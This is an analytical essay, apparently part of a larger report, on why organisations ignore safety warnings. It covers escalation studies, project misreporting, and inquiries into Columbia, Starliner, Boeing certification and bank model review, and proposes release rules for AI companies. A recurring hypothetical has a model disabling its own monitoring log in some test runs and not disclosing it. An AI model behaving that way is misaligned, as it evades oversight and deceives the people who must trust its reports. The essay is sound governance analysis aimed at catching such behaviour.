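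Escalation also seems to be common outside the laboratory. Keil, Mann and Rai surveyed specialists in information systems audit and control, who judged that between 30 and 40 per cent of information systems projects had escalated to some degree. These estimates are opinions, and it is easier to see that a project should have been stopped once it has failed. The best predictor of escalation was the completion effect, people's growing reluctance to stop a project as it nears its end. It correctly classified more than 70 per cent of both the projects that had escalated and those that hadn't.

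The completion effect is a problem for AI safety because many of the most informative tests need a nearly finished model. The tester found the log problem five weeks before launch, when the company had already spent most of the model's budget and the sales team may have been booking customers. An early version might have shown the problem when stopping was easier, but she couldn't have been sure that the finished model would behave the same way.

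### Stopping rules and fresh decision-makers

A company can guard against sticking with a failing project by fixing in advance the result at which it will stop, or by having a new person decide later whether to continue. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested five remedies on senior executives, who strongly tended to stick with failing new products. Better information didn't help much, and neither did having executives commit at launch to a stopping rule of their own. A new decision-maker worked best, followed closely by a predetermined rule, but neither removed the bias completely.

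The poor result for better information suggests that the tester needs to do more than get her 200 transcripts in front of the right executive. The difference between the two kinds of rule also matters. AI companies' safety frameworks fall between the two, because executives approve the thresholds before a particular model is ready but can also rewrite them.

Liang used a version of the same business case to test what happens when a product narrowly misses its target. Two groups of MBA students, of 128 and 129, considered a new car part that had been on sale for two years. Some had chosen to launch it themselves, while others took over one that someone else had launched. Some also had a stopping rule. In the first study, the rule required a market share of at least 25 per cent, and the product had 23.75 per cent. In the second, the rule required 10 per cent, and the product had 9.5 per cent.

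| Share who chose to continue | No stopping rule | Stopping rule narrowly missed |
|---|---|---|
| First study: had launched the product | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| First study: new to the product | 35.5% | 68.8% |
| Second study: had launched the product | 60% | 65% |
| Second study: new to the product | 25% | 56% |

Without a rule, the newcomers were more likely to stop than people who had launched the product, by 31 percentage points in the first study and 35 in the second. Most of that gap disappeared when there was a rule that the product had narrowly missed. The rule made no significant difference among people who had launched the product.

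Liang attributes this to the goal gradient, the tendency to try harder as a goal gets closer. The stopping rule gave the newcomers an easier target than the company's original sales goal, and the product had almost reached that easier target. The newcomers judged the product's performance less harshly and thought success more likely.

In the second study, a rule meant to stop the product kept it going. The students read that the company should end the project if its share fell below 10 per cent. The share fell just below that, and a majority of those given the rule still chose to continue. The rule failed partly because somebody still had to decide whether to obey it. The near miss would have mattered less if the product had stopped automatically, or if continuing had needed permission from someone outside the project. Liang still recommends stopping rules, but warns that they may not work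 when the result is close. He mentions earlier research in which no product team reported using one.

Some evidence also supports keeping the same decision-maker. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) presented the initial project as a real option, a first investment that gives the company the right, but not the obligation, to continue later. People who had assessed the project in this form took later bad news more seriously and were less likely to persist with a failing course. In that setting, the benefit disappeared when someone new took over the decision. Perhaps people who have agreed to wait and see are more inclined to look at later results. An AI company could approve a training run in a similar way by writing down beforehand which results would end it, though nobody in these studies tried this with a safety test.

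A 1997 study of banks by Staw, Barsade and Koput also bears on replacing the decision-maker. It linked turnover among bank managers with the recognition of bad loans, and Liang cites it in favour of separating the two decisions. A new manager can admit that a loan has failed without admitting a mistake of his own. But he also has a selfish reason to declare losses early, while people still blame his predecessor, and some banks may replace managers because their loans have gone bad. The experiments therefore give stronger evidence that newcomers see more clearly, but the correlation is still useful because it comes from real banks lending real money.

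One drawback of a new decision-maker is that he knows less about the project than the person he replaces, so he depends more on the people who present it to him, probably including the sponsor. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he would have the formal authority, but the sponsor's real authority might grow.

### What project managers tell powerful executives

An experiment with an imaginary boss can't show whether powerful sponsors in real organisations receive rosier reports. Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*, review about fifteen earlier studies of misreporting on software projects. The most relevant is Iacovou, Thompson and Smith's 2009 survey of 561 project managers about how they report to the executives above them. It covered selective reporting that made projects look either better or worse than they were.

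The executive's power, how well the executive communicated, and how much the manager trusted the executive directly affected how selectively the manager reported. The executive's familiarity with software development had an indirect effect, as did whether the two worked for the same organisation. Making a project look better lowered the quality of the reports, and projects with better reports tended to perform better.

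Carrier Management, a trade publication, reports that the same researchers later concluded that subordinates are less inclined to report accurately the more powerful a project's leader seems. Kelly, in *Inconvenient Truths of Project Status Reporting*, quotes their article as referring to "the power of the sponsor or the project leader". The article also associates lower trust in the senior executive with more misreporting. Of these studies, this one comes closest to direct evidence that a powerful sponsor weakens warnings.

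The evidence is correlational, however. Companies tend to give their largest and most difficult projects to powerful executives, and such projects have more bad news to hide. Misreporting could also cause distrust, since a manager who has been hiding problems for months has reason to fear the executive's reaction. And the survey relied on managers to describe their own reporting, and the worst offenders may not have done so accurately.

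In other surveys in the review, people tended to misreport less if they thought their organisation followed its rules strictly, and more if they thought those around them acted out of self-interest. People who liked taking risks and people with high career ambitions also misreported more, and AI companies presumably employ many of both.

A simulation based on the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 project managers is the source of a frequently repeated estimate that status reports on high-risk software projects are biased 60 per cent of the time. Of every 100 such reports, 40 would be too optimistic, 20 too pessimistic and 40 about right. The simulation did not compare actual reports with the facts, but the estimate is still a useful reminder that staff have reasons to exaggerate problems as well as to hide them.

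### When auditors stop trusting the project, and vice versa

If staff can't be relied on to report bad news, an obvious answer is to send in auditors. Keil and colleagues studied an American state that did this. Its oversight board graded every major software project green, yellow or red each month, and could cut off a project's funding by withdrawing its certification. The researchers chose nine of the 37 projects the board supervised, spread across six agencies, and interviewed 95 people, some more than once. Eight of the nine projects were graded green at the start.

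In some of the projects, the interviews revealed a cycle of distrust. The team thought the auditors' scrutiny was unfair and unhelpful to the project, so it became defensive about what it reported. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and asked for more information. The team then became even more guarded, so closer scrutiny could lead to more misreporting.

The study can't show whether the state would have been better off without auditors. It had no unaudited projects for comparison, and the auditors may have pressed hardest on teams that were already hiding things. The board also sponsored the research, and the agencies had a say in who was interviewed. But the board had little reason to want a finding that its audits can backfire, which makes that finding more credible.

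AI companies that invite outside evaluators could start a similar cycle. A project team that expects evaluators to misunderstand its work might answer only the questions the evaluators ask, and the evaluators might then treat every redaction as a cover-up. Giving the evaluators the raw transcripts might help prevent this, and the team would also have fewer status reports to write.

Earlier interviews by Keil and Robey, which the review describes, found the mum effect even among IT auditors, who sometimes hesitated to report bad news about troubled projects. At an AI company, an internal auditor's report that delays a launch could affect the auditor's colleagues, salary and any shares they hold. Ronald Thompson, one of the researchers, suggests adding a project office outside the reporting line, a gentler measure that would let a manager raise a problem without going to a supervisor first.

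### Engaged sponsors and successful projects

These studies make powerful sponsors look like a liability, but professional project managers tend to want more sponsorship. In July 2014, the Project Management Institute, a professional body for project managers, surveyed more than 1,000 sponsors and project staff. Its report, *Executive Sponsor Engagement* (2014), calls an actively engaged sponsor the top driver of project success. The institute wasn't a disinterested observer, since the report recommends more training for sponsors and a consulting firm helped produce it. Respondents may also have credited sponsors with the success of projects that were going well anyway, and sponsors may prefer to spend their time on such projects.

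Even if the finding is right, it doesn't contradict the one about misreporting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strong sponsor raises the share of projects that finish on time from 50 to 70 per cent, and lowers the share of serious flaws that reach the decision-maker from 80 to 60 per cent. A survey about success would detect the first change, and one about reporting would detect the second. The institute measured success by whether projects met their goals, kept to time and budget, and avoided growing in scope, so a project could count as successful while endangering people who don't know it exists.

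The two surveys also asked about different qualities, engagement and power. An engaged sponsor turns up, listens and solves problems, while a powerful one may do none of these. Trust and good communication affect how managers report, so a sponsor who has both may get more accurate reports as well as better results. The worst case for safety would be a powerful sponsor whom staff rarely see and don't trust.

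Sponsors seem to be poor judges of which kind they are. In the institute's survey, 88 per cent of sponsors said they frequently listened actively, but only 42 per cent of project managers said sponsors did. The gaps were similar for motivating the team and communicating well. The two groups agreed only on whether the sponsor had authority over the business unit affected, which can be checked on an organisation chart.

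Even a sponsor who listens well may not have time to hear concerns. Sponsors in the survey handled three projects on average and spent 13 hours a week on each, or 39 hours a week on top of their regular jobs. The institute lists removing roadblocks among a sponsor's most important tasks, and a sponsor that busy may see a safety review as a roadblock.

### How much of this applies to AI companies

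The finding that most plausibly applies to AI companies is that people defend decisions they feel responsible for. Studies have found this among students, executives and experienced employees, and the meta-analysis supports it, although some attempts to reproduce it failed. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the executives who approve a model's release have usually also backed its development. The experiments give a company some reason to have someone who did not approve the training decide on the release.

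Near misses could plausibly have the same effect on a safety threshold, but this is conjecture. Suppose a company holds any model that disables its log in more than 4 per cent of runs. The tester's 4.5 per cent is just over the limit. Somebody will point out, correctly, that the model almost passed and that the true rate could be below 4 per cent. A newcomer to the project might find these points as persuasive as the sponsor does. Requiring the 2,000 extra runs whenever the result is close would leave less to argue about.

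A bigger difficulty is that the escalation experiments study failing products. People who persist with them lose money, so they are making a mistake by their own standards. An AI model with a safety problem may be selling very well, and an executive who launches it anyway may be right about the profits while other people bear the risk. A new executive would have no old decision to justify, but if his bonus depended on the same launch, he might sincerely reach the same answer. The experiments therefore probably overstate how much a new decision-maker would help with safety, unless his incentives also differ.

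The mum effect could be weaker at AI companies than on ordinary software projects. Participants in Park's experiment were more willing to speak when they expected great harm to the public, and many AI researchers believe their work could cause such harm. This may be partly why so many of them signed the letter about slowing development. They still might not report an ambiguous finding, such as nine odd runs, because it doesn't feel like a catastrophe. The survey figures for software projects, such as the 30 to 40 per cent that escalated, can't be used to estimate how often AI companies ignore warnings.

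An AI company could test the effect of sponsorship on its own staff by giving 80 reviewers the same file on an invented model, with 200 transcripts and a borderline result. Half would also be told that the chief executive had promised customers a launch date, and the rest would be told nothing about who backed the model. In Liang's first study, responsibility shifted the decision by 31 points. If backing had as large an effect, a test of this size would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The reviewers might be bolder than usual because they would know that no real launch depended on their answer. If the promised date still swayed them, the company would have good reason to keep such promises out of reviewers' files.

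## Inquiries and reforms in spaceflight, aviation and banking

Accident investigators can question everyone involved in a decision and read what they wrote at the time, which outsiders have rarely been able to do at an AI company. In spaceflight and aviation, investigators linked serious failures to pressure from people who wanted a programme to go ahead, and new rules followed. Bank supervisors wrote a standard for how staff should challenge the people who build financial models. Nobody has run a controlled test of these reforms, but all three are old enough that some of their weaknesses are visible.

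### Columbia and the missing pictures

A piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during its launch on 16 January 2003. Some engineers wanted better pictures of the wing, which the military might have been able to supply, but NASA never obtained any. The shuttle broke up on its way home on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. According to the inquiry's account, which Spaceflight Now reproduces, NASA engineers or managers made three separate requests for images, and there were at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage.

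The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that managers had reversed the usual burden of proof. Engineers normally had to show that a shuttle was safe. After the foam strike, managers wanted proof that it was unsafe before they would pursue the images, but engineers needed the images to prove it. The invented tester has the same problem if her sponsor wants proof that the disabled log is dangerous before paying for the 2,000 runs that could provide it.

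The managers also faced a deadline of February 2004, which NASA headquarters had set for a major stage of the International Space Station. The Board described the pressure this put on the shuttle programme. The evidence that the deadline kept the engineers from getting their pictures is circumstantial. Foam had hit shuttles before without disaster, so a manager with no deadline might also have thought the pictures unnecessary.

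The inquiry into the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger criticised NASA's "silent safety" system for lacking staff, independence and authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find that these problems had been fixed, but found overconfident managers and a weakening safety culture.

The Board's main organisational remedy was an independent technical authority. According to the summary reproduced by Spaceflight Now, this body would have complete control over the programme's technical requirements and any waivers to them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies. At an AI company, a similar group would decide whether nine runs with a disabled log needed an explanation, so the project's managers couldn't dismiss them as a quirk.

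NASA adopted a modified form of the idea. It now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, and funds them separately from the programmes they check. In 2004 NASA also reported that a new Engineering and Safety Center was carrying out independent tests and reviews across the agency.

Anyone at NASA who thinks a decision is seriously wrong can also use a formal dissent process. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and take the document to the next level of management. The dispute can go as high as the administrator, the head of the agency. This process makes it harder to soften a concern, because the objector helps write what her superiors read.

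### Starliner, two decades later

A flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule tested these arrangements. The capsule carried two astronauts to the space station in June 2024 on a mission planned to last eight to 14 days. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time the capsule couldn't move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA later sent the capsule home empty, and the astronauts returned in March 2025 on a SpaceX craft.

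NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which managed Boeing's contract, wanted two companies that could fly astronauts, so that a problem with one would not ground everyone. NASA (2026) has since admitted that it let this goal influence engineering and operational decisions. The influence of backing from above is much better documented at NASA than at any AI company, although the agency's statement doesn't name a particular sponsor. According to NASASpaceflight (2026), witnesses widely believed that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, wrote that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds".

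An independent team interviewed 66 people, from engineers to senior managers. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes the team's finding that some interviewees saw optimistic presentations by "strong personalities" at NASA and Boeing as lobbying, and that this discouraged dissent. One person compared arguing the other side to pushing a rock uphill. Some felt that NASA had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. The Board had criticised the same reversal of the burden of proof after Columbia.

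Roberto (2026), who had earlier analysed how leaders play down ambiguous threats, noted that the report described NASA and Boeing leaders communicating a "posture of risk acceptance". Such a posture can discourage warnings even if no one forbids them, because engineers who repeatedly hear that the risk is acceptable know what conclusion is expected of them.

Roulette quotes an official who said there "wasn't a clear path for conflict resolution between the teams". NASA had a formal dissent process throughout. Perhaps people didn't know how to use it or thought it too slow for a crew already in orbit. The official may also have meant disputes between NASA and Boeing, which a process for NASA's own staff was unlikely to settle.

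The sceptics did win the most important argument during the flight, despite strong advocacy on the other side. NASA brought Starliner back without the astronauts, and during the descent another thruster failed, leaving no backup for controlling the capsule in one direction. If the remaining thruster had failed with people aboard, they would have died. The published accounts don't establish whether the technical authorities deserve the credit for NASA's decision.

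The safeguards worked less well before the launch. Thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed flights, and tests had shown that they might overheat. NASA accepted the risk without resolving the problem. For 41 of the 60 months before the flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch date, so there was rarely a good time to start a long investigation.

After the Starliner test flight, NASA had to decide whether to classify it as a Type A mishap. This is its most serious class, for mishaps that cause more than $2 million of damage or in which the craft unexpectedly leaves controlled flight. According to Isaacman's letter, the costs were 100 times the threshold, but NASA declared no mishap at first, partly out of concern for the programme's reputation. Wattles reports in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’* that NASA initially let the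 Commercial Crew Program investigate itself.

This scoping decision affected more than the paperwork. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, said that classifying the Starliner event soon after docking would have made it much clearer who had authority to decide how the crew came home. NASA took 21 months to declare a serious mishap, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. The inspectors blamed ambiguous reporting rules. *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* reports that NASA agreed to clarify them.

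Isaacman took over in December 2025, so he could condemn these decisions without criticising himself. The independent team's findings can't be explained that way, because it finished its report in November, before he took over.

### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers do some of its certification work. At Boeing, more than 1,000 employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts on the FAA's behalf. Although Boeing pays them, the law treats them as separate from the company while they do this work, and they must act independently of it.

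Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Fortune (2024) reports that critics in Congress said Boeing's managers had put undue pressure on the employees who certified its aircraft. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, which the House transportation committee later obtained, 39 per cent of the certifiers who replied had perceived potential undue pressure. The survey doesn't prove that pressure caused the crashes. Both began with flight-control software that reacted to a faulty sensor, and a certifier under no pressure could have missed the danger too.

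FAA rules already required Boeing to prevent interference with this work. In 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which made it unlawful for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with the certifiers. The act also gave the FAA more control over who could be a certifier and required the agency to make manufacturers adopt formal safety management systems. In 2021 Boeing moved the management of the certifiers away from its design engineers and business units, and a year later it gave the certifiers an ombudsperson.

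The act also ordered an expert review, which reported in February 2024. Over a year, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted more than 250 interviews. According to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that determine who is furloughed first.

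The panel's details show how an organisation can adopt a reform and keep its old practices. Some engineers still reported to their old supervisors and had little or no contact with the new ones, despite the change "on paper". The written procedures still described the old structure. The company supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career took part in Boeing's annual audit of her certification work.

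Boeing employees doubted that the company's anonymous reporting system was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, who didn't always enter the concern in any system. A manager could also end up investigating a report from within his own reporting chain.

FAA staff described cases in which Boeing had reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both the certifiers acting as the FAA's delegates and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. Even a certifier who is fully protected from her employer can be overruled this way.

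The panel had no measurements from before and after the reform, and Boeing gave it none of the performance data it requested on these measures. Its verdict therefore rests mostly on documents and what people said, and some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them first. However, the panel criticised FAA managers even though one of its members managed the FAA office that oversees Boeing.

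The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepts all 53 recommendations. Senator Cantwell said in April 2024, in remarks published by her office, that interference was still occurring. The reform probably helped, but nobody measured how much.

Boeing's executive pay had barely shifted towards safety. In 2022 product safety accounted for about 4 per cent of the annual bonuses its executives received, so a sponsor responding to that formula would still care mainly about the other things it rewarded.

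### Effective challenge at banks

Banks use statistical models to price loans and estimate losses, and the people who build or use a model often want it approved quickly. In 2011 American supervisors told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026 but kept the term, which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to do it, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence" to bring about change.

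A review can fail if any of these is missing. The tester has the expertise to challenge the model that disables its log, but she has little standing. An executive from another division has the standing but may not understand the log's purpose.

A loss at JPMorgan Chase showed how little a standard can do by itself. In January 2012, nine months after the guidance on effective challenge was issued, the bank's investment office began using a new model that roughly halved the measured risk of its trades. The bank's own inquiry later found that the office had pressed the model's reviewers to hurry, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook its flaws. The trades lost about $6 billion.

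The 2026 version leaves banks more room for judgement. The Federal Reserve states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards, so a bank won't face criticism merely for departing from it, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices. Each bank also decides which of its models are important enough for a rigorous review. Validation normally comes before a model's first use, but an "urgent business need", which a sponsor with a launch date is likely to claim, can justify using the model earlier with tighter limits or closer monitoring.

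The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the supervisors call "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank still has to choose suitable controls for such systems, but the guidance doesn't set them out. KPMG (2026) reports that the supervisors plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

The best-known evidence that standing matters comes from Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013). They scored large, publicly listed American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if, for instance, its chief risk officer was among its best-paid executives. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses and better returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated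 with less exposure to extreme losses in the next.

It is hard to tell whether the risk officer's standing itself protects a bank. A cautious board may both pay its risk officer well and avoid reckless loans, in which case promoting the risk officer at a reckless bank would change little. Following each bank over time would remove permanent differences in caution, but not the effect of a board that became alarmed and then cut its lending and strengthened its risk team in the same year. The study makes it more plausible that standing protects a bank, but it can't show how much protection an AI company would get by promoting its head of safety.

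### Five rules an AI company could write

OpenAI and Anthropic already have advisers, reporting channels and board committees, but their published rules leave gaps. These inquiries suggest ways to fill them. The time limits below are starting points for a company to adjust.

| Rule | Cost | Likely way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Only managers outside the project set a reviewer's pay, promotion, assignments and place in any layoffs | A second chain of managers, and reviewers who know the project less well | The sponsor passes on complaints informally, or reviewers keep working for their old boss |
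| Someone outside the project decides within two working days whether a model or change needs review; if nobody decides, it does | More reviews of trivial updates | The project splits a large change into small ones, or calls a launch an experiment |
| A safety concern without a written answer after seven days goes to the board's safety committee in the objector's own words | Directors spend time on weak or repeated concerns | Someone sends an empty reply on the sixth day |
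| Before any override, the decision-maker writes down reasons that address the evidence, and the reviewers can add a reply | A delay of a day or two, and a document that a court might later demand | The sponsor persuades reviewers to soften their advice, so there is nothing to override |
| After a serious finding, someone who neither backed the project nor gains from its launch decides whether it continues | Time for that person to learn the facts, and some good models lost or late | The company calls the finding minor, or appoints the sponsor's ally |

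The evidence is best for separating pay and reporting lines, because the expert panel saw Boeing try it. The panel's findings also suggest a simple check. Once a year, the company could ask each reviewer who decided her last pay rise and who assigned her last piece of work. If she names the sponsor's deputy, the separation isn't working. Reviewers who hold company shares would still gain from a successful launch. The company could replace the shares with more cash, but it might struggle to hire good reviewers while its share price was rising.

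Starliner is the main argument for taking the scoping decision away from the sponsor, because the decision about whether a serious mishap had happened affected the reputation of the programme that had it. An AI company would also have to count changes to a model cumulatively, because five small updates can add up to a different model. The reviewer should therefore compare the latest version with the last one that had a full review.

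Under the seven-day limit, if nobody answers the tester's concern, the directors hear about it four weeks before launch, which leaves time for the 2,000 extra runs. At Boeing, employees preferred to tell their managers, and some of those conversations never reached a formal system, so the seven days should start when she tells her team lead. A company could shorten the limit to two days in the last two weeks before a launch.

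An empty reply ("Thanks, we're looking into this") would meet the response deadline unless the objector can reject it. She could have one chance to say that the answer doesn't address her concern, and if she did, both texts would go to the committee. Directors would then see some poor concerns. But if staff raised 40 in a month and managers properly answered 36, the committee would have four to read, which seems manageable for people whose job is oversight.

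Written reasons for an override would have helped the Boeing certifiers whose decisions FAA managers reversed without consulting them. The easiest way for a sponsor to avoid needing an override is to influence the reviewers' advice before it becomes final. To guard against this, the reviewers could file a dated draft before discussing it with the project, then explain any later changes. However, people write more timidly when they know that a lawyer may read the draft. A short form might get more honest answers than an essay. It could ask what the reviewers found, why release is acceptable anyway, and what would change the decision.

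Experiments on failing products support changing the decision-maker, and NASA came to regret letting a programme investigate itself. But this would be the hardest rule to follow, because if the chief executive is the sponsor, every other executive works for the sponsor. The decision would have to go to the board's committee or, at Anthropic, perhaps to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and either would need its own technical staff to avoid relying on the sponsor's. The company would also have to define in advance what counts as a serious finding. The definition should include a model disabling monitoring and failing to disclose it.

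### Where the comparison with AI fails

Engineers test a spacecraft's thruster to establish its limits, such as the highest temperature at which it has worked. Starliner's managers had such limits, though they may have argued about whether to accept a thruster outside them. A technical authority gets much of its power from controlling exceptions to requirements like these. AI companies have few such requirements. There is no accepted standard for how often a model may disable its own log, for example, so an AI company's technical authority would have to invent one before it could refuse to waive it. A sponsor could reasonably object that the number was arbitrary.

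The investigations also moved far more slowly than AI companies do. The Boeing panel took a year, and NASA took 21 months just to classify one flight. OpenAI released Astra within weeks of warning that it might be at the Critical level. A dissent process with several layers of appeal could still be running when the company replaced the model in dispute. The rules above therefore set deadlines in days, and a missed deadline sends the concern to a higher level or the model to review.

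Boeing's certifiers also act for a regulator, the FAA, which must approve the aircraft and can take back the certification work, whereas reviewers at most AI companies have only the authority their employer gives them. The same five rules would be weaker there, because the executives bound by them could repeal them the month before a launch. A company could partly fix this by requiring its board's consent to any change and delaying the change until after the next release.

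Bankers can check many models against what happens later. If a model predicts that 2 per cent of borrowers will default and 6 per cent do, the reviewers know it was wrong. AI reviewers have no such record to learn from when the risk is a rare catastrophe. A model might behave well for 10 million conversations and still do something terrible in the next, so years without an accident would be little evidence that the reviewers had challenged it effectively.

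Some of the differences make safety concerns easier to handle at an AI company. NASA couldn't fly Columbia 2,000 times to see what foam does to a wing, but the tester can repeat her task that many times for the price of a week's computing. The company can also keep every log, release a model to a few customers first, and withdraw it from its own servers within hours. A sponsor who refuses to let someone check a concern therefore has a weaker excuse than a shuttle manager had.
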